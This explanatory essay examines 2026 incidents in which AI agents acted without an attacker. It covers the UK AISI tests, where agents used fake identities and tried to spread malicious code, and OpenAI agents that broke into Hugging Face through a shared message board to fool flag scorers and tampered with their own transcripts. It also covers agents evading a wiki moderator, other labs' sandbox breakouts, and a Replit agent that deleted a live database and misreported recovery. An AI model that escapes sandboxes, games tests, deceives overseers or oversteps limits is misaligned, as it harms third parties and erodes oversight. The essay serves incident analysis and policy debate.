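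In its first statement, Anthropic told Axios that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). On August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company again noted that the model had run without its usual safeguards and with internet access that AISI had provided. It also accepted that failures in both security controls and model behaviour had contributed to the incident, eWeek reports. Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and kept its latest Claude model out of the UK's pre-release testing.

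Anthropic judged its model more harshly by October. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day as AISI's inquiry, says that the unsanctioned actions in nine runs "impacted real people and organizations". The company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). An AI company has an interest in blaming the test set-up, so this criticism of its own model carries some weight.

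OpenAI, whose model took two of the 19 actions, published a parallel disclosure, according to the website Noqta. AISI says it is working with both companies on the investigation.

### Was anyone directing the agents?

One well-documented case is enough to show that incidents without an attacker happen, which is the op-ed's first claim. The effect on real systems is not in doubt in this case, because the agents acted on GitHub and contacted real developers, and GitHub confirmed the breaches of its terms. AISI also has transcripts of the agents' steps.

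A stranger could in principle have directed the agents by planting an instruction on the open internet, which they spent days reading. AISI reports no sign of this and attributes the conduct to the task. The simulations had no internet connection, yet Mythos 5 still tried to deliver malicious code to uninvolved people in 60 per cent of runs, which makes a hidden outsider even less likely. Some later agents in July did follow instructions they found online, but other agents in the same exercise had written those instructions.

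AISI is the more plausible source of direction, since it told the agents to hack something and did not tell them to leave strangers alone. But the US agencies' definition allows for implicit limits, and that limit is easy to infer. A security tester hired to break into a company's network would not assume permission to deceive an outside software developer. This argument is weaker for the runs with the faulty prompt, which suggested that the solution lay outside the permitted scope. The best evidence for the op-ed comes from the runs in which the agent had proper instructions and acted the same way.

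The tests cannot show how often this happens outside exercises run by experts. AISI removed the developers' safeguards, set a very hard hacking task and gave the agents internet access, a combination that it says the public cannot get. It found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Järviniemi and colleagues say that their results come from hacking challenges and provide no evidence about other kinds of work. The Record reports that AISI has begun scanning about 40,000 samples from its past evaluations for comparable behaviour. The scan should give a better estimate of how often it happens in tests, but not in everyday use.

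## Incidents at AI companies and in everyday business use

The UK tests were a single exercise, and AISI had connected the agents to the open internet. Cases from other operators with different set-ups are better evidence of whether incidents happen without an attacker. The best documented of these cases is the July break-in at Hugging Face.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models write code that exploits known security flaws, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An agent proves success by retrieving a flag from the target software. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had run the models without the filters that normally stop high-risk hacking, to measure the most they could do. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages from a server inside the company.

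Some ExploitGym tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw they specify cannot be exploited. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the agents rarely gave up on them, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

On July 8, an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for help on the package server, where agents in other sandboxes could read it. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. Other agents found the message and replied, and the server became a message board. Agents also reached the internet, and on July 10 one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

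The next day, agents began running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 production machines, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face cut them off on July 13. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions in the whole attack, and Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed.

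The agents also used four accounts on four other online services, with credentials that were already public. They stored data in one account, relayed traffic through another and only read from the other two. They also operated from an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, had left open to anyone on the internet. Modal's chief technology officer told Axios that the incident did not compromise Modal's own platform.

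On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had driven "end to end". At the time, the company thought the agents might be running on a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, rebuilt the compromised machines, and found no sign that the intruder had altered the public models and datasets on its site.

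Meanwhile, from July 13 to July 19, agents still active inside OpenAI got into the company's own research systems and gained full control of one cluster of machines. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of its part in the break-in when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had found during the investigation, and discovered that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

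OpenAI went public on July 21. This sequence of events is good evidence that nobody at the company ordered the attack, since a company that had would be unlikely to tell its victim about the stolen credentials.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR published their findings on August 26 as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Most news reports repeat its figures.

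According to METR, roughly 1,200 agents used the message board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, gives the same numbers of agents but describes the 70,000 items on the board as messages, although METR's count also includes files. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, writes "more than" 1,200 and 700 where METR writes "roughly".

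OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark, a total that few reports mention. Only a small minority ever used the board. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined it.

METR also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their flags would be checked, so that they could fool the check. This corrected OpenAI's July account, which said the models broke in to get the test solutions. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag.

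OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and the break-in did not raise their scores.

This odd motive supports the idea that such incidents are harder to investigate than ordinary attacks. An analyst at Hugging Face could have inferred the intruder's purpose from the stolen data only by guessing that it was trying to pass a test and had misunderstood how the test was scored.

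The agents' written reasoning is also evidence about whether anyone instructed their actions. One agent noted that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope". Another wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites this exchange as an example of agents taking on goals from one another.

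Some agents directed others. METR estimates that one coordinator sent about a tenth of the work assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents recruited others for experiments that would probably make the recruits fail their own tasks. But OpenAI was running all of these agents, and according to METR, the board began with an agent asking for help, not with a person. If a fellow agent counted as an "adversarial source", the US agencies' definition would exclude one of its clearest examples.

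### How far the record can be trusted

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, but the agents had tampered with some of them. At least 96 transcripts, around 7 per cent, contain commands that differ from those the agent ran. All the examples METR noticed were small tests, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the scorer, not human investigators. METR could not rule out having missed more elaborate cases.

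OpenAI did not preserve about 10 per cent of the agents' activity logs, Kahn writes. The three reviewers could not read all the rest, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR itself calls "often-unreliable". They also could not run the internal research model that had done most of the hacking. OpenAI set the scope of the review, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

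METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Fortune that groups like METR depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

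These limits affect the detailed claims about motive and coordination more than the basic claim. Hugging Face had recorded the intrusion on its own machines, in a log of more than 17,000 events, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI then admitted responsibility, against its own interest, and the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings. This case alone would be enough to support the op-ed's first claim, that incidents happen without an attacker.

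### Spreadsheets and protein files

There were message boards before the one in July. OpenAI's technical report traces the practice to training runs in May, in which the agents' tasks were unrelated to hacking.

On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to several files on Google Drive. It had no internet access and could not open them, so OpenAI had unintentionally set it an impossible task. The agent tried to get online by attacking the package server, but failed. On May 12, another agent needed a protein database that it could not reach, so it left a note on the server asking any other agent to upload the file. On May 13, an agent with the same task used a stranger's exposed credential to search Hugging Face for the file.

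By late May, agents that had shared information through such notes were getting onto the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this, but the managers who later handled the security response did not know what it meant. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected agents probing the research network during an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised against stopping it as unnecessary. Heavy use by agents brought the server down on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the message board, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. A new board appeared the next day.

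The May cases are less dramatic than the break-in but more relevant to ordinary use. The agent in the break-in had been assigned to hack as part of a test, while a spreadsheet with links that don't open is a common office problem. OpenAI also describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package but instead copied the original by exploiting a flaw in the test interface.

Even so, these agents were in training, where a model gets rewards for completing tasks, and some were experimental models that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI says its public products have safeguards that were missing in the July tests. The May cases show that an agent may attack a computer system when nobody has mentioned hacking, but they don't show that the agents a business can buy do this.

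### The German wiki and the government websites

Other OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming that anyone can edit, as a message board. Reuters reported that members of the AI safety group Nightingale found more than 15,000 edits on the site in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) puts the total at 18,000 messages, signed with 3,700 self-chosen names. The agents exchanged test answers, ways round restrictions and ideas for impersonating the site's moderators.

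A moderator started deleting the pages in June. According to Business Today (2026), the agents noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and made backups with names beginning "ZZZ". For several days, the agents made roughly four new pages for every one the moderator removed. They made their last edits on June 22, and the moderator needed five more weeks to clean up. The harm was small financially, but it fell on somebody with no connection to OpenAI.

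OpenAI confirmed the case only after Reuters reported it. It called the activity misalignment, similar to incidents it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events. Before that confirmation, the evidence that the agents were OpenAI's was good but circumstantial. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, which a prankster could have chosen, and the activity stopped abruptly after people or entities linked to the company visited the wiki.

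Ars Technica thought the agents were probably taking a hacking test, but some of them seem to have had more routine work. One of the backup pages on the wiki had a name that referred to construction wages. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers traced the same group of agents to text-sharing sites, where they exchanged over 100 messages about a task on Iowa cancer statistics. It adds that these agents had permission to use the web, unlike those in the Hugging Face attack.

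In the most serious of the new finds in Nolan's account, agents searched the web for API keys, which are codes that let a program use an online service, and used other people's keys to get crime statistics from an FBI site. The data were public, and the researchers stressed that the agents had only got round limits on automated access. Using other people's keys could still count as a cybersecurity incident under US law if it broke the site's acceptable use policy.

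On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with Census Bureau data and two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. OpenAI found that the agents had read only public information, and it found no sign that they had used the regulator's credentials or changed anything (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). These events may have been too minor to count as control incidents.

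The same day, the research lab Transluce reported a more worrying case, in which agents that appeared to come from OpenAI attempted a crude hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its site or databases. Transluce also found activity on the sites of other federal agencies and five states, but could not clearly attribute some of it to OpenAI. Until somebody identifies who ran those agents, nobody can rule out that a person told them to do it, so their activity adds little to the op-ed's case.

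### Anthropic, Meta and Google

In early September, Tuquero reported that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. By September 9 Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. The company reviewed all four in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which does not cover the UK tests.

In each case, a model was taking a cybersecurity test and had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The models broke into real outside systems. One of them, Mythos 5, also uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where programmers get code for their own projects.

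Anthropic judged the models' behaviour in these four cases to be misaligned, not just accidental, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, even if they could be described as doing what they were told. Unlike in the UK incident, it found no attempt to conceal anything.

If Anthropic is right about what the models could recognize, the incidents fit the US agencies' definition fairly well, because the agents had evidence that they were outside the simulation. The Hugging Face break-in is a clearer case, because some agents noted in their reasoning that the target was out of scope.

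Meta's case is weaker evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Meta told one of its models to hack a fictitious company in an internal test, and the model broke into a real company whose website used the same name. No outside attacker was involved, but the model may have just followed an instruction that matched two targets. Whether this was a control incident depends on whether the model had reason to notice the mistake.

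Google confirmed that its models, too, had entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express put the number at three (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

Counting these cases, models from four rival developers have broken into real systems during tests, so the problem is unlikely to come from one company's training methods. The tests could still share a flaw, since the developers all run similar hacking exercises.

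### Agents at work in businesses

Most businesses will never run a hacking benchmark, so they are more likely to lose data to an agent that already has permission to use it.

In a well-known example from July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin was building with it. Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, posted at the time that he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable.

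The Replit case involved no sandbox, no hacking task and no reported hostile instruction. The agent broke an explicit limit, so the event would meet the agencies' definition of a control incident if the loss of a live database counts as significant. It would also be a cybersecurity incident, because the data became unavailable. The evidence is weaker than for the Hugging Face break-in because it consists mainly of a customer's posts and Replit's acknowledgement, but Replit had no reason to admit a fault it did not have.

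Tuquero describes a smaller case from August 2026. A man asked his AI assistant to book a gym class. The assistant booked classes several weeks further ahead than the gym allowed, removed another person from a waiting list and moved its user up a place. Nobody lost money or data, and few people would call this a security incident. But as in the larger cases, the assistant pursued its user's goal at a stranger's expense without being asked to.

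Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* claims to document 188 real-world cases in which agents in business AI systems caused damage without an attacker. If the count is sound, it is the most direct support for the op-ed from outside the testing labs, since single incidents cannot show how common such damage is.

Cyera is a security company that sells a product for supervising agents, called Agent Guardian, so it benefits if businesses believe that agents are dangerous. This doesn't make its count of 188 cases wrong, but how serious they are depends on whether most were deleted production databases or lost test files. The count is also a total, not a rate.

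An independent database would help. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has no products to sell and runs a public monitor of AI incidents. But the monitor's summaries are AI-generated, and those about the German wiki contain errors. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places the events in spring 2024, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates their start to May 2023. Both dates are wrong, as the agents were active in 2026. A third entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines the wiki incident with the Hugging Face break-in, so anyone counting entries would count the wiki incident three times.

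Besides better counts, investigators need to know why each incident happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes causes in the system itself, such as dangerous training data, causes in its surroundings, such as a prompt injection, and errors of reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. It recommends that investigators tell these apart using the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the agent's tools. News stories about business incidents seldom include such records, so a case reported as having no attacker may have had one that nobody found.

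The table lists the main cases from outside the UK tests, with the harm that operators, victims or researchers have reported.

| Case | Operator | Task given | Uninstructed action | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Solve hacking tasks in a sandbox | Broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems | Private code and credentials taken; machines rebuilt |
| German wiki | OpenAI | Test tasks, some apparently statistical | Used the wiki as a message board | Weeks of cleaning up |
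| FBI statistics | Apparently OpenAI | Apparently a data search | Used other people's access keys | No private data taken |
| Education Department | Apparently OpenAI | Unknown | Attempted a hack | None found |
| Four Anthropic incidents | Anthropic | Hack simulated targets | Broke into real systems | Unauthorised access; one malicious package published |
| Company with the same name | Meta | Hack a fictitious company | Broke into a real one, perhaps by mistake | Unauthorised access |
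| Three companies | Google | Tests | Entered real systems | Unauthorised access |
| Deleted database | Jason Lemkin, using Replit's agent | Build an application | Deleted live data | Temporary loss of data |
| Gym booking | A private user | Book a class | Overrode booking limits and a waiting list | A stranger lost a place |

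## Whether the operators are to blame

People made mistakes before most of these incidents. OpenAI set its agents unsolvable tasks and left them a server they could all write to. AISI did not tell its agents to leave strangers alone. At Anthropic, a configuration error connected supposed simulations to the internet. If mistakes like these fully explain the incidents, then the incidents were ordinary negligence involving a new sort of software, which would weaken the op-ed's claim that they differ in kind.

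The claim that these incidents differ from attacks is easier to defend. In earlier hacking with AI, an adversary told the AI to break in, and a person stayed involved to some degree. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) pointed out that the Hugging Face case apparently had neither feature. The dispute is mostly about whether the incidents differ from ordinary failures and who should be held responsible for them.

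### The case against "rogue"

In a Techdirt article, Glyn Moody objects to the word "rogue" because he thinks it hides the important issues. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, thinks it hides OpenAI's responsibility and lets the company avoid it. The word implies that an agent independently decided to do something prohibited, but he sees no sign of a prohibition. OpenAI's agents turned to hacking techniques when they had trouble collecting data from government websites. The company could have told them not to enter private servers, and because it did not, Higgins suspects that it wanted to see whether they would.

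Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, says in GovTech's *AI Agent’s Unauthorized Hack Fuels Calls for Stronger Safeguards* (republished from the Los Angeles Times) that even the most sophisticated agent "will sit there dormant until a human being prompts it". She also calls the companies' security practices insufficient. In the same story, the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru accuses companies of turning their bad practices into marketing material.

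Part of the confusion may come from the word "autonomy". An AIhub article on the "accountability vacuum" contrasts two senses of the word. For Kant, autonomy was the capacity of rational beings to give themselves moral law, and it was the basis of moral responsibility. Engineers mean only that a machine works without real-time human direction. Someone who hears the engineers' word in Kant's sense may blame the machine. Christopher Whyte similarly told VCU News that it is dangerous to confuse autonomy with intention or consciousness.

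These critics are right that agents cannot take the blame. Higgins is less convincing when he says that nobody restricted them. That may be true of agents with permission to browse the web, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a sandbox without direct internet access, and one of them noted that its plan might be out of scope. Higgins's suspicion about OpenAI's motives also goes beyond his evidence, since a company can leave out a rule because it never thought the rule necessary, as AISI did.

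Chowdhury's point is true, but it settles less than it seems to. An employer also sets an employee's work in motion, and we can't tell from that where the idea of using a stolen password came from.

### The misalignment reading

Many AI safety researchers are more interested in that last question. Kapoor and Narayanan describe these researchers as seeing the incidents mainly as a crisis of alignment that will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly. On this view, the incidents will become more common and damaging as agents become more capable. Better security would be only a temporary answer, because developers are training models to be good at getting past obstacles. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, told the Los Angeles Times that the incidents possible in one to three years might be far more extreme.

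The best evidence for this reading is that agents sometimes went ahead when they had the information they needed to stop. Mythos 5 continued its attack in all 25 of AISI's replays, even with 16 clarifications that the target was a real person. OpenAI, as quoted in Above the Law, said its models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and went to extreme lengths for a narrow goal, which missing security controls don't explain.

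None of this requires an agent to have desires. Whyte compares the break-in to an AI that, when asked for the most efficient way to cross a river, suggests putting up a tall building and toppling it over the water. He calls this anomalous, not malicious. So even if Higgins is right that AI cannot think for itself, the models could still be misaligned in the sense that they tend to use means their operators did not want.

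The word "misaligned" can also serve as an excuse, but finding the cause inside the model does not clear the company that made it. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in. The company replied that it had worked to address "misaligned model activity" and that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. That reply makes misalignment sound outside the company's control, but OpenAI trained the models, and Bonta treats their tendencies as part of his accusation. He alleges that the company developed "dangerous models that fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and deceive the people monitoring them.

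### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle view

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI is a "normal technology" that society can manage by dealing with specific risks, as it has with earlier technologies. In their essay on the summer's incidents, they partly agree with both camps.

They begin by agreeing with security practitioners that OpenAI did not protect itself adequately. They write that known methods of AI control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. They use "AI control" to mean security against AI agents through measures that limit what an agent can do, whatever its model tends to do.

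They disagree with the practitioners who regard this as 30-year-old security in a new setting. They consider control an unsolved problem and argue that today's methods will not contain more capable agents, so companies and governments need to invest in better methods. They share the safety researchers' sense of urgency but hold that alignment alone cannot prevent such incidents. They think an extra dollar or hour is more likely to help if it goes into control, which companies have neglected even though usable techniques exist.

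They also reject the assumption that an agent out of control is catastrophic in itself. They would identify particular dangers and build defences against each. Hacking is urgent because agents can carry out an entire attack by themselves. Biological and military risks need their own defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that policymakers should make this clear. But a company that accepts responsibility still has to find a way to prevent the next incident, so Kapoor and Narayanan also want research on control, work to turn that research into usable tools, and organisational changes so that companies adopt them.

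The July record supports the last of these especially well. OpenAI's monitoring tool worked in June, but the company did not act on its alert.

Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism is less well supported. They find it encouraging that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. But the incidents that become public are mostly those in which agents left tracks, so the public record would look much the same if other agents had hidden theirs well. They also admit that they used to be too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. This matters because their plan still depends on companies using the controls available to them.

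### Normal accidents

In its essay on OpenAI's agents, FAI takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Writing in 1984, after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Perrow argued that even flawless management could not prevent every accident in modern infrastructure, because in some systems the parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and a fault spreads before anyone understands it well enough to intervene.

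The July break-in resembles this in some ways. A package server, some impossible tasks, a missing check and a stranger's exposed credentials all contributed, and none looks like the cause of a break-in by itself.

OpenAI's response to the June alert shows that its management had flaws. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that known methods would have prevented the attack, it was not a normal accident in Perrow's strict sense.

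Perrow used his theory to suggest that society might redesign or abandon its riskiest systems. The FAI essay concludes more mildly that society can decide it would rather accept an accident than rebuild the technology, and that it should welcome accidents it can understand because they help people prepare for deliberate attacks. The essay's example of the Morris worm suggests that calling an incident an accident need not excuse the company, though critics of "rogue" might say it does. A Cornell commission decided that Morris probably had not intended the chaos, but it found "reckless disregard" for the consequences and held him partly responsible. It also held his profession partly responsible, noting that the computing culture around him lacked clear security norms.

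Engineers who work on safety-critical systems are generally less fatalistic than Perrow. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies one of their methods, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, to AI. An analyst using this method treats people, rules and machines as one control structure and looks for where control failed within it. The blog essay *Engineering a Safer World*, which draws on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, describes loss of control more as an unfolding process than as a single decisive moment.

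By that approach, the break-in started in May, well before July, when agents left notes for one another. An analyst would ask why the early signs that one OpenAI team noticed did not lead to action. The analyst would not have to choose between blaming the model and the sandbox.

### An opening and its use

AISI's work suggests that both the model and its surroundings matter, though critics and safety researchers often argue as if the cause had to be one or the other. All seven models faced the same set-up, and five of them took no unsanctioned actions, so the set-up cannot explain the difference between them. However, some of those five may have been less capable, and they averaged only about nine runs each. In the replays, AISI kept the model the same and changed the instructions, and one explicit prohibition prevented most of the attacks. An operator who leaves out such a rule and a developer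 whose model needs it both bear considerable responsibility.

A misconfiguration explains how an agent could get out, but not why it did. NIST, NSA and CISA list an agent's use of a human error among their examples of control incidents, so the event can be a control incident even if the critics are right about the human error.

The definition also assigns no legal blame. An operator may have foreseen an uninstructed action, or may have been careless. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the companies to a tiger owner who doesn't lock the cage. The owner didn't intend what the tiger did, but knew it was possible and is responsible for leaving the cage unlocked. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that Nelson hesitated to apply the comparison fully to AI models. The comparison still shows how someone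 can be responsible for an incident that has no hacker.

These incidents differ from most ordinary failures, but only in their cause. A badly configured server leaks data to whoever happens to find it, whereas an agent may look for such a server, use what it finds there and then try another. That difference alone doesn't mean defenders need entirely new remedies.

### Intent and the federal hacking law

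The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that such laws assume a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act.

At a Senate hearing in September, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on OpenAI's summer. The result, he said, would read like a criminal indictment with a confession in it. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes Ohm and several lawyers who explain why the replacement is difficult in court. Prosecutors can charge an employee, who has intentions, but with an agent they would have to prove that a human or company defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used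 to lead the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, said he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present law.

The commentary *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* explains the gap by noting that the intent has to belong to a defendant. It cannot belong to the model unless the law treats the model as a person, and nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, similarly told Tucker that even if an agent is in some sense acting intentionally, it would be hard to attribute that intention to the company.

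Some lawyers think operators could be liable for recklessness. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, cite a part of the CFAA that covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and thereby "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company might meet this standard if it told a highly capable model to exploit software, disabled its safeguards and left it with a link to the outside world. They also think victims might be able to sue.

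The difficulty is that the provision requires intentional access, even though the damage need only be reckless. In the precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite, the defendants meant to reach the machines but not to harm them. Morris designed his worm to enter other people's computers. In a 2021 case, a court let a claim proceed against Porsche over a software update that it had sent to customers' vehicles and that caused damage. OpenAI, by contrast, did not mean its agents to reach Hugging Face at all.

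Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, told Johnson that the first company whose agents broke into a system could plausibly say it did not know they could do this, but that ignorance would be hard to claim after a second, third or fourth incident. This is a good argument about negligence, but a weaker one about the CFAA, because a company can know that agents sometimes break into systems without knowing that one of them is breaking into a particular server.

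Criminal charges look unlikely for now. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, thinks the Justice Department could use existing laws against a company that tests agents recklessly. But the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should go after people who create models intending to commit a crime, which would exclude a company whose test went wrong.

### The California lawsuits

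Civil claims can avoid some of these problems. On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. It argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

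The suit combines two California laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The first is the computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access it. The second, in force since January, applies when an AI allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Defendants who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm".

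This second law prevents companies from using their agents as an excuse, as Higgins and others worried they would. LASST still has to prove the rest of its case, including that OpenAI acted "knowingly". It alleges that the company knew hundreds of agents were running out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The public record is mixed, since some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs and others had not understood them. OpenAI may also be able to argue that the law refers to harm to the plaintiff, while the agents broke into Hugging Face, not LASST. The company calls the suit "completely without merit".

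Bonta claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to contain them, and that it broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that he wants an injunction, fines of $2,500 per violation and the surrender of profits. His claims rely less on the break-in itself than on how people at OpenAI decided to run the tests and what they decided to tell the public, so they don't require a court to find intent in an agent.

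Much of Bonta's case depends on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. He says the company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. He also lists earlier episodes, including the German wiki and an attack on RubyGems, a public repository for programmers. Only episodes before July are relevant to whether the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable, while later ones matter more for the injunction because they could show that the danger continues. He also says that agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys, and that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems. Bonta has yet to prove any of this in court. OpenAI objects that he is singling it out.

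### Developers and users

Tort law, which covers compensation for harm, offers a more general route. A negligence claimant has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, but not that it intended the harm. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) explains that agents complicate this because they produce outcomes that their developers and deployers cannot fully anticipate. A company might say that nobody could have predicted a message board on a package server. A claimant could answer that the company needed to foresee only the general danger of an escape from a hacking test, not exactly how it would happen.

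Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI labs were asking for an exemption from liability, and that he opposed one.

Blaming "the operator" is simplest when one company does everything, as OpenAI did when it trained the models, built the agents and ran the tests. In the case of the deleted database, Jason Lemkin was both the victim and, under the US agencies' definition, the operator. A claim over the lost data would more naturally be against Replit, which supplied the agent. If a business buys an agent that one company built on another company's model, a court might have to divide responsibility among all three.

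## How likely such incidents are compared with attacks by people

The op-ed's third claim is that incidents without a hacker are likely enough to plan for. The usual reply is that people who misuse AI are the greater danger. The news aggregator RealClearPolitics (2026) listed a November 21 Washington Post opinion piece under the headline *The Real Cyberthreat Is Rogue Humans, Not Rogue AI*. Franzen (2026), writing about AI in general in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries less about AI wiping out humanity than about people who use it to oppress and kill others.

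Hiltzik (2026), in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, argues that nothing AI does happens entirely on its own. He writes that OpenAI deliberately disabled the guardrails that would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that other hacks apparently happened because managers left AI systems running unattended. But his "humans behind the bots" include careless operators as well as criminals, and the op-ed describes a careless operator's stray agent, so his column supports the op-ed about as much as it opposes it.

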